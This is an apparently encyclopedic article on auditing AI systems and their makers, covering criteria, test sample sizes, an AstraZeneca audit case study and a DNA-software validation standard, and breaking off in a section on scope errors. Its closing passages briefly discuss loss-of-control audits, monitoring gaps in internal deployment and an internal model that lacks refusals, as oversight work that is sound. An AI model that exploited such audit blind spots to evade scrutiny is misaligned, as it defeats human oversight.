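# Auditing AI systems and the organisations that build them for safety and trustworthiness

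## What an AI audit is and what it examines

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated requirements. The auditor reports the result to someone who will rely on it, such as a hospital buying software, a company's board, an insurer or a regulator. Legislators and standards bodies write the rules for AI, and regulators and courts enforce them. With an audit, these bodies and the public don't have to rely only on the developer's word that it follows the rules.

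Auditing is much older than AI. *Auditing of AI* (2024) traces it to financial audits and to safety audits of workplaces, food producers and airlines. A safety auditor checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law. Social scientists used the word "audit" for a different method, which Kun (2025) describes in *Can AI be Accountable?* Two testers who differ clearly in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how the testers are treated across many such pairs. Sandvig and colleagues applied this idea to algorithms in a 2014 article, and Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, date the field of AI auditing from that article. The word "audit" therefore covers both outsiders testing a website and inspectors with access to the company's files.

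### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general handbook from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far an organisation meets the audit criteria. Accountants also require a reader. *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales (ICAEW), is based on an international framework under which an engagement counts as assurance only if at least one person besides the party responsible for the subject will use the report. Together, these definitions give an audit five parts: a subject, criteria, evidence, an independent auditor and a reader who relies on the result.

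In a hypothetical example, a hospital's emergency department uses a model built by a software company. The model reads a new patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure and proposes how urgently a doctor should see the patient. The hospital's board wants to know whether staff can rely on the model.

According to Mökander and colleagues, the subject of an audit can be a system, an organisation, a process or any combination of these. They propose three layers of audit for large language models, which also fit the triage model reasonably well. A governance audit would look at how the software company decides that a version is ready and who can stop a release. A model audit would look at the training data and at performance on test patients. An application audit would look at the product as the hospital uses it, including the screens, the nurses and the queue at night. A good result at one layer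 can hide a failure at another. For example, a model that ranks every patient correctly still does harm if the nurse never sees the ranking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies with the most capable models, uses the term "abstraction error" for checking a part and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They can come from law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. "A nurse can overrule the model, and the software records every override" is a usable criterion because two auditors who looked at the same ward would probably agree on whether it was true. "The model is safe" is too vague for that. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

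ISO defines evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and can be verified. The auditor usually works from samples because time and money are limited. At the hospital, that might mean reviewing two hundred patient files, reading the log of overrides and asking night-shift staff how often they ignore the model. A finding is the auditor's conclusion about whether the evidence meets a criterion.

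Who reads an audit matters because the audit has no force of its own. Kun describes accountability as a relationship in which a forum can demand information, discuss it with the party that acted, and impose a sanction. An audit supplies the information. If the hospital's board learns that the company skipped its tests but cannot withhold payment or switch the model off, its patients are no safer.

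### Audits and neighbouring activities

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "audit", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. In a hospital, for example, these activities would look quite different from one another.

A model evaluation measures what the model does. Suppose the company's engineers run the model on ten thousand past cases and report that it marked 93 of every 100 heart attacks as urgent. Nobody has decided whether 93 is enough, or checked that the past cases resemble this hospital's patients. An auditor can use the figure as evidence after examining how the engineers got it, and can then compare it with a requirement of, say, 95. Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement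 or analysis of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim. The audits they propose involve both.

NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, defines red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, most often by adversarial methods. A red team might enter contradictory symptoms, or play a patient who has learnt which words get them seen sooner. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the team may not have looked in the right place. Bogen adds that red-teaming can have two quite different aims. A search for unforeseen harms needs a wide range of testers with few restrictions, while a test of one known safeguard needs specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. A hospital that orders "red-teaming" without deciding which it wants may well get the wrong kind of test.

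An impact assessment identifies who could be harmed and how badly. Before buying the model, hospital staff might list patients who speak little English, small children and people whose heart attacks cause no chest pain. Because the output is an open-ended list in order of priority, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes such assessments from audits. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) classes them as self-assessments, which will often be the starting point for an independent check. An auditor could later check whether the hospital did anything to protect the patients on its list.

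Certification is a third party's written statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems. It may follow an audit, but many audits don't lead to certification. A certificate reports only that the standard was met, so the hospital needs to know which standard was used and which part of the company it was applied to. NTIA treats an audit as broader than a "conformity assessment", which demonstrates only that a product, process or organisation fulfils specified requirements. An audit can also test the developer's claims, or judge how trustworthy the system is regardless of those claims.

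### Internal, customer and third-party audits

Auditors also differ in whom they work for. ISO distinguishes first-party (internal), second-party (customer) and third-party audits. In an internal audit, staff of the software company who do not build the triage model check whether the engineers followed the release procedure. In a customer audit, the hospital sends its own people to examine the supplier. In a third-party audit, an organisation independent of both, such as a certification body or a regulator, carries out the audit. Some third-party audits are compulsory. Mökander and colleagues note that New York City requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions.

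The case for counting an internal audit as independent depends on the distinction between managers and the board. ICAEW makes this distinction when an outside practitioner examines a client's operations for the client's own use. The managers are responsible for the operations, and the board, as a separate party, can rely on the report. The same distinction applies to the internal audit function that Mökander and colleagues describe, which reports directly to the board, although the company employs the auditor. ISO asks internal auditors to be independent of the function they audit where practicable, but concedes that full independence may be impossible in a small organisation. An engineer's review of their own model is useful but does not count as an audit.

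More independent auditors tend to have less access. Internal auditors can see nearly everything, but Mökander and colleagues warn that they are more likely to collude with the people they audit, and that managers may ignore recommendations that threaten the business. External auditors are easier to believe but often see less. A customer's audit falls between the two. A hospital auditing its supplier, for example, has patients to protect and a contract to bargain with, but it may employ nobody who can judge the supplier's test reports, and other hospitals may never hear what it found.

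Brundage and colleagues want the largest AI companies to be audited by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information, and they use four AI Assurance Levels to grade the confidence that such audits can give. They argue for outside auditors partly because a developer competing for market position also decides whether its own system is too risky to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. A close-knit team can also talk itself out of its doubts, and an outsider who has seen several companies may notice problems that the team no longer sees.

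### Compliance and risk

Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare an organisation or system with predefined standards or regulations, from risk audits, which use open questions to examine how it identifies and controls risks. In a compliance audit, the auditor might ask whether the company retested the model after the March update, as the contract requires. A risk auditor might ask how the company would find out if the model began to miss strokes, which can expose a danger that no rule covers.

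In 2023 Mökander and colleagues argued that compliance audits alone were unlikely to give adequate assurance for large language models, because standards and regulations had yet to emerge and a model with so many uses did not fit the rules of any one sector. The first reason has weakened now that laws such as the EU's AI Act require risk management systems, but the second still holds. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), on lessons from the biopharmaceutical industry, adds a practical reason. A multinational faces different laws in different places and often cannot audit every office against the same substantive standards, but it can ask every office the same open questions and let local managers justify their own arrangements.

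Much auditing tests a system against expectations set beforehand. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI as part of larger systems, found quantitative outputs such as performance measures and statistical tests in 53.4% of the documents it covered. Exploratory work instead used questions that prompt people to think about where a system could fail, or compared an AI's mistakes with those of radiologists. Some auditors combined the two approaches, starting with a risk assessment to decide what to target. That order seems sensible for the triage model, since the board would learn very little from a precise test of the wrong thing.

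There is some disagreement about whether open questions belong in an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* reserves the term for checks against legislation or another standard framework. Risk audits differ from these checks less than they seem to, because a risk auditor also needs a requirement to check against. The requirement is just broader, for example that the company has a working method of finding and controlling dangers. Without one, the auditor has no finding to report. Applying a broader requirement takes more judgement, because two competent auditors may differ on what counts as "working".

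A company can satisfy every narrow requirement and still miss the hazard that matters. This problem is worst when the company writes the requirements itself. Brundage and colleagues point out that verifying a company's claim has limited value if the claim is only that it "thought about safety", and they want auditors to apply outside standards and informal best practice as well. Bogen similarly argues that assessment against a defined standard is good at forcing specific action but should not come at the expense of broader inquiry.

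### Shneiderman's fifteen recommendations

By 2020, companies, governments and professional bodies had published hundreds of documents on responsible AI. Most stated principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability but offered few ways to show that anyone followed them. An auditor cannot check a claim such as "Our systems treat people fairly" because it does not specify which records to examine, what test to apply or what result would count as failure.

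In October 2020, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studies how people use computers, offered an answer in *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice*, borrowing from fields that already had ways of managing dangerous technology, such as civil aviation. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists fifteen recommendations at three levels. Teams should build reliable systems through sound software engineering, organisations should build a safety culture through management, and industries should arrange trustworthy certification through independent oversight. The table gives all fifteen in their original order, with the evidence each could leave for an auditor of the triage model.

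| Level | Recommendation | What an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 1. Audit trails and analysis tools | Logs of what the model proposed, what staff did and who changed the code |
| Team | 2. Software engineering workflows | Records of data collection, cleaning and labelling |
| Team | 3. Verification and validation testing | Test plans and results for each version, including failures |
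| Team | 4. Bias testing to enhance fairness | Error rates by patient group, and the team's response to gaps |
| Team | 5. Explainable user interfaces | The screen itself, and trials with nurses |
| Organisation | 6. Leadership commitment to safety | Budgets, and occasions when leaders delayed a release |
| Organisation | 7. Hiring and training oriented to safety | Job descriptions and training records |
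| Organisation | 8. Extensive reporting of failures and near misses | The reports, and what changed after them |
| Organisation | 9. Internal review boards for problems and future plans | Minutes, decisions and recorded dissent |
| Organisation | 10. Alignment with industry standard practices | Comparisons of company procedure with the standard |
| Industry | 11. Government intervention and regulation | Filings and correspondence with the regulator |
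| Industry | 12. External audits by accounting firms | Earlier audit reports and the company's replies |
| Industry | 13. Insurance that compensates for AI failures | Policy conditions and claims |
| Industry | 14. Non-governmental and civil society organisations | Outside tests and published complaints |
| Industry | 15. Professional organisations and research institutes | Little about the company itself; mainly standards to use as criteria |

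The team-level practices are the auditor's best source, because the work itself produces records. The magazine Research Features, in a summary of the paper, compares the audit trail to a flight data recorder. The trail accurately records who did what and when, including who designed, coded, tested and revised the system, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure or a near miss. If a stroke patient ended up at the back of the queue, the trail would show whether the triage model, a faulty sensor or a hurried nurse caused the error.

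Evidence at the organisational level is more uneven. Minutes and incident reports are concrete records, but a small number of reported near misses may mean either that a ward is safe or that its staff are afraid to report them. Leadership commitment is the hardest of the fifteen to inspect. According to Research Features, leaders can show it through explicit statements about values, vision and mission, but such statements are easy to write. An auditor learns more from what leaders did when putting safety first meant missing a deadline.

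The industry-level recommendations mostly supply the other parts of an audit. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) proposes that accounting firms conduct independent audits, insurers compensate for failures, civil society groups advance design principles, and professional bodies develop voluntary standards. Regulators and professional bodies write the criteria, and regulators and insurers also read the report and can act on a bad one. Shneiderman later moved government regulation to a fourth level of its own, as number 15, and external audits became number 11. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also presents four levels.

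Shneiderman then addressed audits more directly as second author of a paper led by Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University. Its proposals include risk assessments that list threats to public safety in advance and audit trails that record the context of failures, according to *How Can We Make AI Safe?*, an article from UMIACS, Shneiderman's own institute at Maryland.

Research Features reports that Shneiderman expected wide adoption of his fifteen recommendations to take decades, that no industry is likely to implement them all, and that each still needs research to validate it. It also reports that a complete AI system contains chips, training data, software tools and web services from many suppliers, and that these can change from day to day. An auditor's records from last month may therefore describe a version of the triage system that the hospital no longer runs.

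The list also sets no thresholds for the activities it names. It includes bias testing but no limit on the acceptable gap between patient groups. The company could follow all five engineering practices, keep immaculate records and still ship a poor triage model, and an auditor using only the list would have no grounds to fail it.

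## Turning principles into criteria that can be checked

Statements of principle leave an auditor even more to decide than a list of practices without thresholds does. The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* call for a well-defined context of use and validation in proportion to risk. Two drug companies could do very different amounts of testing and both claim to follow these principles. Before an audit starts, somebody has to turn such principles into criteria an auditor can check.

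### From principle to pass mark

Turning a principle into a criterion that can be checked takes six steps and ends with a pass mark, which is the result that counts as meeting the requirement. The table shows all six steps for the principle "fair", applied to the hospital's triage model with invented numbers.

| Step | What it settles | "Fair" for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The value at stake | The model treats patients fairly |
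| Requirement | What has to be true, and for whom | Of patients having a heart attack, the model puts fewer than 1 in 100 in the lowest urgency category, both among fluent English speakers and among patients who need an interpreter |
| Safeguard | What the organisation does to make it true | The company tests every new version on both groups, and a reviewer outside the development team can block the release |
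| Evidence | What the auditor needs to see | Release records, the reviewer's decisions, and past cases with a confirmed diagnosis |
| Test | How the auditor compares evidence with requirement | The auditor runs the current version on 300 past heart-attack cases from each group, picked at random, and counts those in the lowest category |
| Pass mark | Which result is good enough | None in either group, and a completed review for every release since the last audit |

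Most disagreement arises over the requirement, because people mean different things by "fair". One doctor may want the model to mark the same share of patients as urgent in every group, while another may want it to miss the same share of real emergencies in each. If heart attacks are more common among patients over 70 than among patients under 40, a model can satisfy both doctors only by raising more false alarms about the younger patients. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) cites a list of more than 20 fairness measures and notes that some definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive.

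The requirement in the table caps one dangerous error in each group, and follows neither doctor. A model that made this error with 0.9% of the patients who need an interpreter and 0.1% of the fluent speakers would meet it, although the first group would run nine times the risk. A hospital board that finds this unacceptable needs a further requirement limiting the gap. Whether to add one is a decision about values, and the board should make it and give its reasons before the audit starts, so that the auditor doesn't have to set the criteria as well as check them.

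The safeguard matters because a test covers only one version of the model, and an auditor would learn very little from its results about the next one. The pass mark in the table requires test results as well, because an auditor could not tell from release records alone whether the reviews ever catch anything.

The evidence may be weaker than it looks because the test can only use past patients whose heart attacks doctors confirmed. If staff sent home a woman who could not explain her pain in English, and nobody ever diagnosed her heart attack, she is missing from the test cases. Such gaps are probably more common among patients who need an interpreter, so the test would make the model look better than it is for the group the requirement is meant to protect. An auditor can look for missing cases by comparing the list of people sent home with later admissions and deaths.

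AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) covers much of the same ground with its VCIO model, which breaks a value down into criteria, indicators and observables. According to HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, each value comes with questions about things an assessor can observe, and the assessor grades the system from A to G, as on a fridge's energy label. The method doesn't settle which grade is good enough. Adra's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, on a later standard built on the model, explains that the standard sets no minimum level and leaves companies, users or governments to set their own. The hospital's board could therefore compare a system graded C for fairness with others, but would still have to decide whether to buy it.

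### How many tests a pass mark needs

A pass mark means little unless the number of tests is also given. Suppose the triage model puts 1 in 100 heart-attack patients in the lowest category. It then has a 0.99 probability of handling any one test case correctly, and the probability that it handles 300 independent cases correctly is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. Because this is just under 5%, an auditor who sees no failures in 300 tests can report, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

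If none of *n* tests fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. If some tests fail, the limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. Two failures in 300 tests is an observed rate of 0.67%, but it supports only a claim that the true rate is below about 2.1%.

| Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate after 300 tests | Tests needed to support a rate below 1% |
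|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

If the hospital requires a failure rate below 1% and the auditor finds two failures in 300, the model has not met the pass mark. But the auditor has not shown that the model breaks the requirement, since the true rate could well be 0.5%. The auditor should report that the evidence does not support the claim that the rate is below 1%.

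Good systems can also often fail an audit that uses a small sample and a strict pass mark. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would complete 300 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. If the auditor planned 628 tests and allowed two failures, the same model would pass about 39% of the time, and the hospital would have equally strong assurance. A company confident in its product therefore has a reason to pay for more tests.

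The auditor has to fix the number of tests and the pass mark in advance. If the company could draw a new set of 300 cases after each failed attempt, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would have nearly a 40% chance of at least one perfect score in ten attempts. The company could then show the auditor only that score.

Testing for fairness makes the required sample size harder to reach, because each group needs its own sample. A hospital might see only 40 heart attacks a year among patients who need an interpreter. Forty tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 7%, and collecting 300 cases would take more than seven years. The hospital could pool cases with other hospitals, or its auditor could report the weaker figure. The worst choice would be to test 300 patients of all kinds together and call the result fair, since the sample might include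 only a handful who need an interpreter.

All these figures assume that the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another. Results from 300 cases that a research nurse typed up neatly are weak evidence of how the system will handle a patient at three in the morning, with an interpreter on a bad phone line. Testing ten slightly altered versions of each of 30 patients is closer to running 30 independent tests than 300. More tests of the same kind would not fix either problem, so the auditor has to explain how the cases were chosen as well as how many there were.

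### AstraZeneca: from principles to an audit

AstraZeneca, a drug company based in Cambridge with more than 76,000 employees at the time, made an unusually well-documented attempt to audit AI against its own principles. Mökander and Floridi, both then at the Oxford Internet Institute, followed the work for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and sat in while the auditors questioned staff. They also interviewed 18 people, some more than once, for an hour or two each, and found new interviewees through earlier ones. They took notes but made no recordings.

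AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the university administered. The Mökander and Floridi paper discloses this and acknowledges that such funding can pressure researchers to report what the company wants to hear. A companion article, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, has three AstraZeneca employees among its five authors. Quite a few of the reported details don't flatter the company, and those probably deserve more weight.

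In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published its principles. Its use of data and AI was to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. Drafting them had taken more than six months of workshops and consultations. The company's business areas run fairly independently, so the board let each develop its own way of governing AI as long as it respected the principles. Four company-wide measures supported them:

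- a compliance document that broke each principle into more concrete statements
- an online playbook with guidance on developing, testing and deploying AI, and on the regulations for different uses
- an AI resolution board to review high-risk uses, together with an internal consultancy service to advise staff and monitor projects
- an audit by an outside firm

The compliance document only partly turns the company's principles into criteria an auditor can check. Under "fair", the company says that it will "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and will treat people fairly and equitably in the design, process and outcomes of its systems. An auditor can't easily fail a company for not endeavouring, and the second commitment uses "fairly" to explain "fair". The company's interpretation of transparency was more useful. According to *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*,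 every business area had to be open about its use of AI and the strengths and limitations of its systems, and an auditor can at least ask a business area to show where it has done that.

The audit took place in the last quarter of 2021, lasted 14 weeks and required about 2,000 person-hours. AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated it, and a large professional services firm, which the researchers had agreed not to name, carried it out. The auditors reviewed governance across the company and then examined selected projects in depth by interviewing decision-makers and sampling documents. They did not test any individual AI system, or review source code, datasets or model outputs in detail. They wrote for managers inside the company.

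The auditors used open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair or robust, rather than a yes-or-no checklist. Mökander and Floridi thought the most fruitful moments came when staff and auditors argued about how to measure such things. These arguments probably helped the project teams, but they also meant that people were still working out the criteria during the audit. An outsider reading the report would have found it hard to say what a failing project would have looked like.

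#### Deciding what counts as AI

AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems its principles covered. Internal auditors wanted a broad definition so that no risk would be missed. Some managers and statisticians feared extra paperwork for methods that had worked for decades. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques.

The company used examples to clarify which systems its principles cover. Its playbook lists the capabilities that bring a system under the principles and gives examples of what is and isn't covered. The principles don't apply to a t-test, a routine comparison of two averages, when a researcher runs it during data analysis, but they do apply to an automated statistical test that sorts patients into the arms of a clinical trial. The mathematics might be much the same, but the second test affects what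 happens to people. Staff then class each covered system as low, medium or high risk, depending on the kinds of harm it could do and how much it decides without human judgement.

Examples are easy to apply but cannot settle every case. *Challenges and Best Practices* describes a trade-off between how precise a scope is, how easily staff can apply it and how widely it holds. Classification mistakes also matter more if specialists look only at the top category, and CDO Magazine reports that AstraZeneca's expert teams now concentrate on high-risk, high-impact areas.

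Despite the list of examples, AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI, so the auditors depended on the business areas to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. People asked to volunteer a project for inspection may well offer one they are proud of, though nothing in the study suggests that managers hid their worst projects. A sample chosen in this way supports conclusions only about the projects in it. The hospital's auditor would have the same problem if the software company picked the 300 patients.

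#### Different ideas of risk, and rules nobody had read

Staff in different parts of the company understood risk differently, so two managers could call a system "low risk" and mean different things. Many research staff worked with patients or their data and thought of harm to patients. One interviewee said that colleagues with years in data protection heard "AI ethics" and immediately thought of privacy breaches. Sales and marketing staff tended to think of financial or contractual risk. The auditors kept the same objective everywhere and varied how they checked it, which seems a reasonable compromise. Worked examples of low, medium and high harm, like those the company wrote for the definition of AI, would probably have helped too.

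About four full-time staff at AstraZeneca coordinated the work during 2020 and 2021, and embedding the principles across the business took a year after they were agreed. Even so, some parts of the company had still not heard of the compliance document by the time of the audit. The coming audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, although some interviewees worried that preparing for it had become a goal in itself. The company has since started a company-wide training programme with an accreditation in generative AI, according to the business school IMD.

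Software from outside suppliers was also hard to audit. The auditors asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their training data, but for this software neither they nor AstraZeneca could get a full answer. One employee had tried to get the data from a partner and failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that managers may outsource sensitive projects if the criteria apply only to in-house work, and recommend writing the criteria into procurement.

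The AI audit puzzled some AstraZeneca staff because it did not examine any AI systems. One said it dealt only with basic assumptions and the completeness of documents, and asked what this had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi reply that a review of processes needs less access to secret material and can improve systems that the company has yet to build. They also accept that such a review cannot verify what a self-learning system will do over time. Their study described the difficulties of auditing but did not measure whether the audit changed any system. AstraZeneca's managers learned a good deal about their safeguards, but the audit did not measure any model's error rate.

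### A standard that laboratories could meet without meeting its aims

American DNA laboratories have run many tests of their software and have a national standard for doing so, but they have difficulty with the pass mark. When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, a laboratory may use software to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are if a named person contributed to the sample than if that person did not. An analyst supplies some of the inputs, including an estimate of how many people contributed. In March 2025 the makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said 91 US laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

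Before using such software in casework, a laboratory has to test it on samples of known composition. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board sets out what those tests must cover in its *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018. In two federal cases, *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, judges excluded software results because the case samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with standards, including the board's, as a reason to admit the evidence.

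In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) asked whether a laboratory could comply with ASB 018 and still miss the standard's aims. They treat the laboratories' validation studies as audits, although a laboratory checking software it wants to use is less independent than a third party. They found five reports in a public repository, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They picked out every sentence in the standard containing "shall", which marks a requirement. They then searched each report for passages that could satisfy these requirements, and found that all five reports could be read as compliant.

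That result depends on a deliberately generous reading. For example, the researchers accepted two samples as enough for one requirement on variability. A stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. Of the five reports, only Maryland's claimed compliance with the standard, and three predated it. All five concerned STRmix, and probably about a hundred such reports exist. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this kind of software. The study therefore shows what the standard's wording allows, but not how often laboratories take advantage of it.

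#### The wording that allowed it

ASB 018 requires validation studies to address accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Sensitivity here is the software's ability to support the presence of a person who contributed DNA, and specificity is its ability to support the absence of a person who did not. The standard mentions "predetermined specifications" only in its definition of validation and does not require laboratories to write any down. The reports accordingly described results as "high" or "as expected" without stating in advance what would have been too low. In Maryland's tests, false positives reached 1.3% and false negatives 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected.

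The requirements also cover the software's performance separately from the inputs that the user can vary, although the two should be assessed together. A laboratory can comply by measuring error rates with the correct number of contributors and then, in a separate exercise, changing that number to see whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. Palm Beach and Maryland used the correct number in their main performance tests, but nobody knows it in real casework. In New York's 2021 study, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several of the false negatives came from such mixtures. Under the standard, laboratories are to "consider" the effect of these mistakes, but they don't have to measure it.

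The standard calls for "sufficient studies" but explicitly sets no minimum number. To test precision, meaning how much the answer varies when the software repeats the same analysis, Maryland used one four-person mixture and New York's 2021 study used eight samples. For sensitivity and specificity, Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York tested 40. Jin and colleagues found that none of the laboratories explained why its numbers were enough. If each mixture counted as a single test, 17 tests without an error would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 16%. The real calculation is more complicated because one mixture allows comparisons with several people, and those comparisons are not independent.

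The aim the laboratories most clearly missed was identifying where the software stops being reliable. The standard mentions determining "limitations" but does not define the word or require a list of them. AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* gives the clearest explanation, but the academy states that its factsheets are not meant to interpret a standard. None of the five reports used the observed failures to rule out any type of DNA sample. Some laboratories wrote that a trained analyst would notice and correct a bad result, but they had not tested whether analysts do.

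Many requirements are also vague about responsibility, because they apply to "studies" without naming who must carry them out. A memo at the front of Colorado's report suggests that the software's developer did part or all of the work. Laboratories must document and keep their studies, but the passage about letting third parties examine and reproduce them is less strictly worded. Several reports described test samples only as "varying" in the amount of DNA or in the overlap between people's profiles, which gives an outside expert little information to assess.

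#### Warnings during drafting

Reviewers raised some of these problems in public comments on the draft. One warned that laboratories could meet the standard with studies that were "wholly inadequate". The AAFS Standards Board called the comment non-actionable because it gave no specifics. Other reviewers asked for specific requirements, such as tests with one or two contributors too many, and were told that more detail would be too prescriptive.

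Another reviewer asked for a minimum number of samples, or a rule for how a laboratory must decide that it has tested enough. The board replied that no single minimum could work, because laboratories differ in their methods and in the samples they accept. A laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures only to decide that it would never interpret them. This is a good argument against a universal minimum, but it does not address the request for a rule. A laboratory could choose its own maximum error rate and then calculate how many tests would support it, as in the hospital example.

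In a second round of comments, the AAFS Standards Board agreed to change "should" to "shall" in the clause on misjudging the number of contributors. This made it compulsory to consider the effect of a misjudgment, but the clause kept the verb "consider". The board rejected requests to require access to source code and comparison with other programs, saying these were outside the document's scope.

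#### What the researchers recommend

Jin and colleagues want the writers of a standard to state its aims in detail and then work out the least an organisation could do to comply. If that minimum falls short of the aims, the wording should specify more precisely who must act, what they must do and which preliminary steps they must record. For example, a laboratory that has to test samples like those in its casework must first write down what its casework includes. The researchers ask each laboratory to state its own threshold, one that its results could fail to meet.

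Jin and colleagues also warn against fitting a standard too closely to what its users already do. Four of the five reports could pass as compliant, although three were older than the standard and the fourth, New York's from 2021, does not mention it. This suggests that the standard demanded little change. Earlier research similarly found that New York City's law on AI hiring tools left too much discretion over which tools it covers. Because users of a standard have an interest in flexible wording, Jin and colleagues would involve people who rely on the results or bear the consequences, such as defence lawyers, in writing standards.

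The following table applies their advice to four phrases in ASB 018. The right-hand column is illustrative, and forensic scientists would need to settle the details.

| Wording in ASB 018 | A version that an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Studies "shall address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Before testing, the laboratory records the highest error rate it will accept for each type of sample |
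| Studies shall "consider the effect" of misjudging the number of contributors | The laboratory measures error rates using its own analysts' estimates |
| The laboratory shall perform "sufficient studies" | The laboratory records how many samples it will test and what error rate that number can support |
| Validation includes "determination of limitations" | The laboratory lists the types of sample on which it will not use the software |

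The 2020 text remains in use. A Texas laboratory has fully implemented it since May 2025, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*. The standards board announced a revision in September 2025, according to the *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025), a newsletter from NIST, the US standards institute. The revised standard is also meant to cover how laboratories develop and verify their casework protocol, which involves an analyst's estimate of the number of contributors.

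## Setting the scope, access and depth of an audit

A pass applies only to what the auditor tested. If the triage model handles 300 heart-attack cases correctly on the software company's own computers, the hospital doesn't know how the product performs on the ward, or whether the company will test next year's version as carefully. Before work starts, the auditor and the client have to agree on what the audit covers (its scope), what the auditor may see, and how much checking to pay for.

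### Model, product, process or company

An audit of a model can support a claim about what one version does with a given set of inputs. It is fairly cheap to repeat, and a buyer can use it to compare two models on the same cases. It cannot support a claim about the product, because what happens to patients also depends on the screens, filters and staff around the model.

Testing the product in use fills some of that gap. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in Singapore, run from February 2025, that paired organisations already using generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. In the United States, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, examined seven applications at three levels, from tests of the model up to field testing. Results still depend on the setting, and the same software might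 do worse in a hospital with fewer interpreters.

An audit of a process, such as the review before each release, can show whether a company follows its own procedure. Such an audit, like the one at AstraZeneca, does not measure the error rates of the company's systems.

An audit has the broadest scope when it covers the whole company. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole instead of for a single model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons for looking beyond the publicly released model. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo argues that tests of a final version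 could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving an OpenAI agent, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Brundage and colleagues also treat the company as the most important level of analysis. They want lead auditors to combine evidence about models, the software around them, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for a large share of its computing power may be training or running a model that the auditor does not know about.

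A whole-company audit supports the conclusion most readers want, but it takes the longest, and the auditor still has to sample. The hospital's supplier may also have built the triage product on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a supplier is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too.

### Four scope errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a true finding about one part of a company can mislead readers about the rest.

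"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved product. Suppose an auditor spends a month on a company's public chatbot and finds that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company's engineers, however, use an internal version that lacks those refusals and has permission to change the company's code. The finding about the chatbot is correct, but the internal version poses the larger risk. An auditor can make this mistake less likely by asking for a list of every model and version in use before choosing what to test.

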